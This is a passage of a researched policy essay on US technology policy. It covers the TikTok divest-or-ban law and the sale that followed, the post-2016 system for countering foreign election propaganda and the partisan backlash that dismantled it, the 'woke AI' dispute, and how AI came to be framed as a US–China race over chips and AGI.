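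The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The justices did not rely on this argument, which is much closer to regulating content, because they thought Congress would have passed the law even if its only purpose had been to protect data. They also stressed that their decision was narrow, and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

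This reasoning does not depend on who leads in technology. It also does little to help anyone who wants to regulate American platforms, because no foreign adversary owns Meta or Google. Congress had found a way around the constitutional objections that defeat many state platform laws, but only for companies under foreign control.

### Non-enforcement and the joint venture

The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and President Trump suspended it the next day. The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West* explains that in his order, Trump directed the attorney general to delay enforcement for 75 days and claimed that the law interfered with his responsibility for national security. He extended the delay repeatedly over the following year, although Congress had allowed only one extension, and only for a sale in progress.

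App stores and hosting companies still risked enormous fines if a later president enforced the law, so Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters of reassurance to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. The Department of Justice told Apple that the company had "committed no violation of the Act" and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objects that the legal theory behind the letters would let a president nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

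The delay is hard to reconcile with the argument that TikTok was a threat. ByteDance kept control of the app for a year after Congress's deadline to sell it, while a president who had once tried to ban TikTok regularly boasted of his popularity on it. Either the administration thought the danger was tolerable, or it cared more about other things.

The sale closed in January 2026. A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, runs the American app with a mostly American board. Its three managing investors are Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, which together hold 45%, according to the Office of Legal Counsel. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the legal limit. The joint venture is retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But according to Hiru News, Reuters had reported in September 2025 that ByteDance would keep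 TikTok's American business operations while giving up control of data, content and the algorithm.

It is disputed whether this arrangement meets the law's second condition. Investors in competing companies sued in March 2026, and a former TikTok employee asked to join them under a pseudonym. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* alleges that ByteDance and the American business still have a "deep" operational relationship, through which ByteDance can take data and spread propaganda. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. The people making these allegations have money at stake, but the government's evidence isn't independent either, because the Office of Legal Counsel relied heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel.

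That opinion, published in July 2026, concluded that the device ban no longer covered TikTok. On 10 August, Vought told federal agencies that "TikTok may be used on government devices" (*Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). The White House said that American ownership had removed the security threat (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). Some legislators disagree. A House committee expects TikTok's representatives to answer questions about Chinese influence over the algorithm at a public roundtable on 15 December 2026, after the company pulled out of a similar event in August (Kommersant, *The Information*, 2026).

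### A new owner for the same app

The Office of Legal Counsel held that Congress had banned TikTok because of who owned it, not because of the app's features. It accepted that the new TikTok looks identical to the old one and does the same things. It also reasoned that the device ban would not cover a perfect copy built by another developer.

Instagram launched Reels, a feed of short videos similar to TikTok's, in the United States in August 2020, the same week as Trump's first order against TikTok. The 2024 law does not restrict Reels, and it would not have restricted TikTok's endless feed if an American company had owned the app from the start. The sale therefore did nothing for parents who worried about how long their children spent watching short videos.

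Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, take the continuity as evidence that the original alarm was baseless, since users never had to switch apps. But a change of owner can remove a real danger without changing anything that users see. The better criticism is that Congress left open other routes to the same data. The AI Now Institute cites critics who said in 2023 that China could buy Americans' data from brokers, and that a general privacy law would protect people better than a ban on one app. Congress partly addressed this criticism in 2024 by forbidding brokers to sell sensitive data to foreign adversaries. But this rule also depends on who receives the data, and American platforms could go on collecting it.

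### Why the race frame stayed marginal

American companies' lead in social media is the simplest explanation for the near absence of race arguments there, but how secure that lead looks may matter more. In 2018 nearly every major platform outside China was American, so it was hard to persuade legislators that the US might fall behind. But by 2025 more than a third of American adults used TikTok, and there was still no serious campaign to relax the rules for Instagram so that it could catch up. American developers also lead in AI, where race arguments are common, so a lead can't be enough to prevent them. A social network's lead may look more secure because its users stay partly for their friends, whereas AI developers' competitors can follow within months.

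China's closed market kept the two countries' platforms apart, which helps explain why rivalry attracted so little attention in social media policy before TikTok. This separation does less to explain why AI policy has been different, because people describe a US–China AI race even though OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

Military use separates the two technologies more clearly. An AI model that finds flaws in software or helps to plan an attack is directly useful to an army, while a more absorbing video feed is of little use. Governments do use platforms for propaganda and intelligence, but that is a reason to restrain platforms, as with the Russian trolls of 2016. The officials who signed the 2021 letter therefore had to argue indirectly, by pointing to the research and cyber defences that large companies could afford.

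Few people could also believe that the first country to build a dominant social media platform would stay ahead for good, since Facebook overtook MySpace and TikTok later took users' time from Facebook. Some officials did believe this about AI. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's chip controls stemmed partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The belief may be mistaken, but it makes a delay of a few months seem very harmful.

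Social media harmed users at home, many of them children, whose parents could complain to their own senators. This probably made the argument about rivalry with China less persuasive, though it can't be the whole explanation. AI also harms users at home, and Transformer cites a poll in which voters of both parties preferred a careful approach to AI over being first.

AI's military value and the idea that the race can be won therefore explain the most, because they give a reason to fear delay. The companies' own arguments fit this explanation. Zuckerberg's clearest race arguments during the platform debates concerned facial recognition and a digital currency. Even in a 2022 dispute over the data that platforms collect, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive because America was, as the AI Now Institute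 quotes him, in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI".

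## Election security after 2016 and the partisan backlash

For a few years, both American parties agreed that social media posed a threat because Russia was using it to interfere in elections. Donald Trump's first administration set up much of the system for countering foreign propaganda, and his second shut it down, calling it a tool of censorship.

### What the Internet Research Agency did

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the company had acted at the Kremlin's direction to damage Hillary Clinton and help Trump. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman announced these findings together in a press release, *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s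 Use of Social Media* (2019).

The agency published about 61,500 posts on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Facebook posts in their feeds between 2015 and 2017. Instagram users engaged with the agency's posts 187 million times, more than twice as often as Facebook users did, and the committee judged Instagram the agency's most effective tool.

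Early news reports concentrated on advertisements, which were a minor part of the operation. The agency spent about $100,000 on them over two years, while its operations cost about $1.25 million a month. Only about 5% of the advertisements that people viewed before the election mentioned Clinton or Trump. Most exploited disputes over issues such as race, immigration and guns, and the agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group. In May 2016 it used one Facebook page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another to call a rival protest at the same place and time. It spent $200 on advertising, and people came to both protests.

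### Effects on voters

A large audience doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for such changes among 1,496 American Twitter users. YouGov surveyed them about issues and candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

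One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated the effect on voting as a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

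That interval alone does not exclude an effect in the states Trump won by less than a point. But most of the Russian posts reached committed Republicans, who were likely to vote for him anyway. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only Twitter, although the Senate committee thought Instagram mattered most. The results also depend heavily on the most exposed 1% of the sample, about 15 people. And the study did not examine the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

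Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. If so, some of the damage came from Americans' own argument about Russia.

### How a flagged post reached a platform

In 2016 the FBI left much of the work of monitoring Russian activity on social media to contractors, and Twitter told the Senate committee that it had received no government information about foreign state operations before the election. The committee wanted the government and the companies to share much more information "in both directions".

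The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017, told social media platforms about foreign accounts. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to protect systems including those used in elections. Until mid-2022, CISA also forwarded reports of false election claims to the platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". The State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked foreign propaganda.

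None of these agencies had authority over election misinformation that came from Americans, as the Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* explained. The partnership was a group of four research organisations, led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, that set out to fill this gap in 2020. The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* describes how a post could travel from an official to a company:

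1. A local election official who saw a false claim, such as the wrong date for voting, reported it to a non-profit clearing house for election offices.
2. The clearing house and its partners reported the post to the platform. They also sent it to the partnership, which opened a "ticket", a record that its analysts could add to. Civil society groups and the Global Engagement Center could submit tickets as well.
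3. A junior analyst checked that the claim concerned the election, looked for an outside fact-check and rated its severity. Analysts found a fact-check for about 42% of the relevant tickets.
4. A senior analyst traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread.
5. If the post appeared to break the platform's own published rules, an analyst or manager gave the company's representative access to the ticket.
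6. The company decided what to do.

The partnership processed 639 relevant tickets. In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, Renée DiResta (2026) reports that platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the links the partnership sent them, labelled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning in front of 1%. DiResta helped lead the partnership, so she has an interest in defending it, but its critics accept the same figures. RealClearInvestigations (2023) emphasises that platforms acted on 35% of the links, and that the largest companies responded to at least 75% of the tickets on which the partnership contacted them.

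The partnership had prepared for foreign interference, but most of what it found was domestic. About 72% of its tickets concerned claims that undermined confidence in the result, and the main repeat spreaders included Trump and his family. Officials had justified the system by pointing to Russia, but it was now helping companies decide what to do about posts by the president's supporters.

### The laptop story and the investigations

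In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. The FBI had warned platforms that Russia might steal and leak documents before the election, as it had in 2016, and some companies had banned hacked material in response. Twitter blocked links to the article and Facebook limited its spread. The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) records that platforms acted because they believed the story came from a Russian operation.

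No evidence of Russian involvement emerged, and federal prosecutors later used the laptop's contents in court. Twitter dropped the block within two days and admitted it had made a mistake. This remains the critics' best example, because a measure meant to stop foreign interference had kept accurate reporting about a candidate's family from voters shortly before an election. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, so it could have corrected the companies' suspicion.

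In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Officials said it would only coordinate the department's existing work, but they explained this badly, and Republicans compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department suspended it after three weeks and abolished it that August.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and gave several journalists access to internal records, which they published as the "Twitter Files". The records showed that FBI staff had sent Twitter lists of accounts to review, including some small American ones. However, the journalist Matt Taibbi wrote in the first instalment that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in Twitter's decision to block the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

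After Republicans won the House, they set up a subcommittee under Jim Jordan to investigate the "weaponization" of the federal government. It subpoenaed Stanford and other members of the partnership, and in November 2023 published a 104-page report that accused them of taking part in a federal censorship operation. According to DiResta, Stanford spent a seven-figure sum responding to investigations and lawsuits. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had led the partnership, largely closed in 2024.

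### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials in May 2022, and five social media users joined them. They argued that officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms into suppressing lawful speech.

The case combined two kinds of contact between the government and social media companies. White House staff had pushed Facebook hard to act against posts that discouraged vaccination, and one wrote that they were "considering our options on what to do about it". The FBI and CISA had mostly passed on information about elections, and CISA typically told companies that it would neither reward nor punish them for their decisions. Two lower courts nevertheless ruled against the White House and both agencies.

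The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 6–3 in June 2024. It ruled only on standing, which requires people who sue to show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about officials' future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their posts. To use past events as evidence, they had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it.

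The plaintiffs mostly couldn't show that the officials' messages had caused platforms to restrict their posts. Platforms had begun restricting their COVID-19 posts before the messages started. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI's warnings about hacked material for one restriction, but his own statement showed that Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best case, but officials' contacts with platforms had subsided by the time she sued.

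Justice Samuel Alito's dissent contains the most persuasive argument against the system. Platforms are easier to intimidate than newspapers, he wrote, because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust cases and need the US government's help against foreign regulators. A request from an official with influence over these matters can therefore work as a threat. Alito pointed to Facebook's removal of posts claiming that the coronavirus had leaked from a laboratory. A Facebook executive attributed the removals to pressure from "the administration and others". The FBI and the Energy Department later judged a leak likely.

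The majority replied that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and sometimes refused officials' requests. This is a good answer to the claim that the government controlled every decision, but a weaker one for people affected by the requests platforms accepted, who may never learn that an official was involved.

Both sides have since claimed more than the courts decided. The full title of Free Press' *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024) adds that the ruling affirmed the government's responsibility to protect people from online misinformation, a question the Court never reached. When the states settled in 2026, a press release from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), said the settlement "concludes" that the government had censored Americans. But a settlement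 is an agreement between the parties, not a judge's finding.

### The closures and the settlements

Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force on her first day as attorney general in February 2025. The order was on the fourth page of one of 14 memos (NBC Connecticut). She said she was doing it to free resources and end "risks of further weaponization" (Latin Times). Trump's first administration had created the task force (Fortune, 2025).

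CISA suspended its election security staff the same month and then cut off federal money for the election offices' clearing house. Congress had already let the Global Engagement Center's authority expire in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor office in April 2025.

In March 2026 the administration settled *Missouri v. Biden*, the original name of the *Murthy* case. The agreement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening platforms to make them suppress protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent, but the news aggregator Particle News reports that it lasts ten years. Particle News also reports that the ban protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states, and that agencies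 may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they don't attach a threat. The agreement therefore still lets agencies warn platforms about foreign propaganda, and the closures have done more than the agreement to stop those warnings.

The government had little reason to contest such cases, because its new leaders agreed with the people suing it. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the "pressure campaign" was among the Biden administration's worst acts of corruption. The Justice Department (2026) also settled with Alex Berenson, a writer whom Twitter had banned over posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The private researchers, however, contested the claims against them, and in the summer of 2026 a judge dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*, the main lawsuit against the partnership's members. According to DiResta, years of access to internal documents had not shown that the partnership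 caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts.

The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections after the closures. It is hard to say how much protection voters lost. Facebook itself eventually uncovered most of the Russian accounts on its service in 2016, but it did not announce them until ten months after the election. In August 2026, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign propaganda and networks of automated accounts, which suggests that the administration still needs some of the work it ended.

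### Why support from both parties collapsed

Foreign propaganda is hard to remove without affecting Americans. Eady and colleagues found that most people saw the Russian posts because ordinary users they followed had shared them. Such shares accounted for 75–80% of exposures by election day. The Internet Research Agency also copied what Americans were already saying about race and immigration, so a rule against its content would have covered many sincere posts.

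One ticket from the Global Engagement Center shows how easily an official looking for foreign propaganda could end up flagging Americans' posts. An analyst searching for foreign accounts had found posts about leaked video calls among left-wing activists. The analyst wrote that they could not investigate further because Americans might be involved, but sent the posts to the partnership anyway, as likely material for foreign propagandists. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, published the ticket as proof that the center had used the partnership to get around its limits and censor Trump's supporters. DiResta replies that 13 of the center's 15 tickets named a specific foreign outlet or proxy, that the partnership ignored six, and that Trump's own State Department lawyers had approved the arrangement.

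DiResta's figures make a large censorship scheme implausible. (The free-speech group FIRE put the center's share of tickets at 5%, but 15 tickets is closer to 2% of the partnership's total.) But Rogers has a point about the principle. If the law keeps an agency away from domestic speech, its staff shouldn't be able to pass that speech to someone else, expecting that a company may act on it.

Critics also complain that analysts mostly flagged claims from the right. Defenders reply that the right made most of the false claims about the 2020 election because its candidate was disputing the result. Settling this would require comparing how often analysts flagged equally false and equally popular claims from each side, but the ticket counts don't allow that comparison.

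Support might have collapsed anyway, because Russia had helped Trump and any discussion of Russian interference cast doubt on his victory. But Republicans backed the Senate's findings in 2019, three years after that victory, and their support fell most sharply once platforms were restricting Trump and his supporters. The TikTok law also addressed a foreign threat, but it didn't regulate users' posts, and it passed with support from both parties in 2024, at the height of the censorship dispute.

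### The "woke AI" dispute

AI oversight has already faced a similar accusation. Conservatives use "woke AI" to describe models they think developers have adjusted to favour left-wing opinions. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, because Google had overcorrected for image generators' tendency to draw mostly white people. That December, a report from Jordan's committee presented federal work on AI bias and misinformation as a new form of the pressure on platforms.

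President Biden's 2023 order on AI was vulnerable to this criticism because it covered so much. It included measures against discrimination and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The repeal also ended the reporting requirement, which had nothing to do with people's opinions.

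The administration then separated misinformation from security in its AI policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In the AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, but it also called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The federal AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of its testing work, whereas the FBI's task force closed.

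This suggests that AI oversight is most exposed to partisan backlash where it judges model outputs about people and politics. Rules against discrimination are already a target. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force models to produce false answers. California's SB 53 is less exposed because what counts as a disaster under the law doesn't depend on anyone's political views. AI rules also have fewer obvious victims. When a platform removes a post, it silences a particular person, who can complain to a senator or sue, whereas a chatbot's refusal mostly limits the company's own product.

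A narrow mandate gives an agency only partial protection from partisan backlash, because a politician can call any safety rule woke and some tests are hard to separate from politics. For example, an agency that measures whether a model can manipulate voters has to decide what counts as manipulation.

The 2025 purchasing order is open to the same criticism from the other side. A government may choose what it buys, and doing so is milder than threatening a company with new laws, but officials still have to decide what counts as neutral, and a Democratic administration could use the same power. In July 2025, while Missouri was still suing the federal government for pressuring platforms, its attorney general went further and demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

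## How AI came to be described as a race with China

China's 2017 AI plan gave American politicians a reason to hurry, unlike the arguments over Russian propaganda and "woke AI". The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote at the start of *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) that it wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage". China Justice Observer's entry on the plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), lists the targets: Chinese AI would keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030.

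The plan did not announce a project to build AGI, but Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He reportedly said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

### From a commission to chip controls

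The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, made competition with China the basis of a government programme. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 its leaders warned in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". *Chapter 9* of the commission's final report told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commission called $40 billion for research a "modest down payment" and wanted America to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

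NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also compared AI to electricity, which Thomas Edison called "a field of fields." The comparison is hard to reconcile with talk of winning. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026), host James Lindsay doubted that anybody had won the electricity race.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that a two-generation lead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that America should keep as large a lead as possible. The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them. The rule limited how fast a chip could calculate and, because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed slower chips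 for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later.

The department justified the controls mainly with a threat argument about Chinese weapons and surveillance. But according to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work came from a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had served on Schmidt's commission and had earlier researched risks to humanity's survival at Oxford. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the idea spread among senior officials that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would keep power.

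### Two races

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this idea in his essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls it the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most AI research themselves.
2. Progress speeds up, and because the best systems improve fastest, the leader's advantage grows.
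3. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that could disable a rival's forces cheaply, perhaps including its nuclear weapons.
4. The leader forces everyone else to stop, and stays ahead for good.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

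The first step now looks plausible, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineers rely on coding agents. The later steps are more doubtful. Graylin, a technology executive turned researcher at the Asia Society, argues that even a brilliant system needs data and physical experiments to discover anything new, and that these take time. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. These objections don't rule out a decisive advantage, but if any of them is right, a country that is behind would have more time.

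The other race is for adoption, and the winner will be whoever supplies the technology the world uses. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this race to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. The leader can still be overtaken, and second place is worth a lot. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

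| | Race for decisive advantage | Race for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Lasting military and economic dominance | Customers, technical standards and influence |
| Effect of a lead of a few months | It could settle the outcome | It matters little if a rival's product is cheaper and good enough |
| Advanced chips for China | Withhold them | Sell them, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American hardware |
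| Chips for other countries | Limit them, in case they reach China | Sell as many as possible |

Biden's officials mostly treated the competition with China as a race to reach AGI first. In January 2025, days before leaving office, they issued a "diffusion rule" that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. President Trump's administration withdrew it that May. Trump's officials disagreed about AGI, but one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not near, there is less reason to try to keep China from reaching it.

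Even so, someone who cares only about adoption might support chip controls. A Chinese company that is short of chips has trouble running its models for customers abroad, and Huawei cannot export many AI chips if Chinese developers need them all. Chip sales to China also create lasting dependence only if China allows it, and its government is paying companies to switch to Chinese chips.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

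DeepSeek, which had about 100 employees, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights.

People on both sides of the argument over chip controls cited DeepSeek. Graylin regards the company as partly a product of American policy. It grew out of a hedge fund that had bought 1,000 AI chips and, he says, needed another use for them after China's government restricted its kind of trading. It hired graduates of Chinese universities, who had become less likely to leave China because of American visa rules. Because it couldn't buy the best chips, it found ways to train models with less computing power, for example by dividing a model into specialised parts and running only a few at a time.

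Supporters of the controls quote DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" but that bans on advanced chips were. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund cited the remark as evidence that the controls were working. A chip shortage can slow a company down and also make it more inventive. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

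In Washington, R1 mostly strengthened the case for fewer rules. David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, which had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence of competition, but it didn't show that reporting safety tests to the government had slowed any company down.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line, as Transformer quotes it, described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster data centre construction, more government purchasing of AI, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. It also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, and so combined policies from both races.

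The administration's decisions on chips leaned towards adoption. In the same month as the plan, it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that this angered many national security experts. In December Trump also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the American government was not racing consistently. The decision made more sense as an attempt to keep Chinese customers than as a way to pursue a decisive advantage.

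### What China's government wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines*, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its position indefinitely, but he argues that China's government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a major state project to build it.

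The strongest evidence for this view is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through six areas, including industry, science and public services, and for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025), points out that the document does not mention AGI and pays little attention to frontier models.

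Sheehan calls it reasonable to suspect that Beijing left AGI out of a public document to hide its interest, and accepts that nobody can rule this out. But he expects AI+ to be the Communist Party's largest effort in the coming years to direct China's scarce chips, money and skilled people, and he thinks its focus on applications probably means that applications remain the top priority. Such plans work because local officials, companies and investors compete to act on the priorities Beijing announces, expecting promotions or profits.

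The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite. It finds general AI among the research topics in the 2017 plan, and describes a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020 and similar programmes in Shanghai and Anhui. It also quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. It argues that spreading today's AI and building AGI are parts of one strategy and reinforce each other.

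This case shows that Chinese officials take general AI seriously, but some of its evidence is weak. It counts the AI+ initiative as a commitment to "applied AGI" because the document promotes AI agents and large models, which nearly every government now does. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI in Silicon Valley's sense or AI with many uses. Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing institute, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body, so his institute is hardly competing in the race that Aschenbrenner described.

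The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, gives AI a much larger role than its predecessor did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He also points to military metaphors and a promise to "win the strategic initiative", and finds the plan's tone strikingly similar to America's. Euclera's translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan* mentions general AI only once, where it says the government will encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan observes in the same forum that the government's annual work report, which sets more immediate tasks, does not mention general AI.

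Some reports made the plan sound more like an emergency effort. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to support its bid for leadership in AI and other fields. In Euclera's text, the corresponding phrase applies to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not to AI models. Chips matter a great deal to AI, but a country that has lost access to foreign chips would want its own whether or not it believed in AGI.

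Computing power is harder to disguise than intentions, and Transformer reports that China's government has made no concerted move to centralise it, as a state-led AGI project would require. The five-year plan does call for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. A network of scattered data centres is poorly suited to training a frontier model, which requires huge numbers of chips working closely together. The plan also orders feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Building them would be one of the clearest signs that China's government had changed course.

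But companies can race without centralised computing. America's government hasn't pooled its companies' chips either, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing to build AGI.

The Chinese army's plans support the threat frame more than the claim that China is racing for a decisive advantage. Janes reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. This is a good reason to worry about what China might do with advanced chips, but an army can use AI to steer drones or sort intelligence without expecting superintelligence.

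### Chinese companies and the capability gap

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Liang has said so publicly, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Graylin thinks such companies are a minority.

Their funding has not matched their ambitions. Sheehan found that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while investment elsewhere rose sharply. These figures exclude what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own data centres, and several Chinese AI companies have since raised money on the stock market. Using a broader measure, Graylin estimates that in 2026 China spends $50–80 billion a year on AI and the United States more than $1 trillion.

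China may be spending less partly because it can't buy the chips, which makes its spending the most ambiguous evidence of whether it is racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have so few advanced chips that betting everything on computing power would make little sense. A supporter of export controls could reply that China looks uninterested in the race because the controls have kept it out. If that is right, selling China H200s might show that it wants to race after all.

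The gap in performance is much smaller than the gap in spending. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year in 2026 scored within a few per cent of leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. Graylin estimated that China was a few months behind in mid-2026. He cited a model that a Chinese food-delivery company had trained entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. This suggests that American controls can no longer prevent China from training large models, though they may still limit how many it can train and run.

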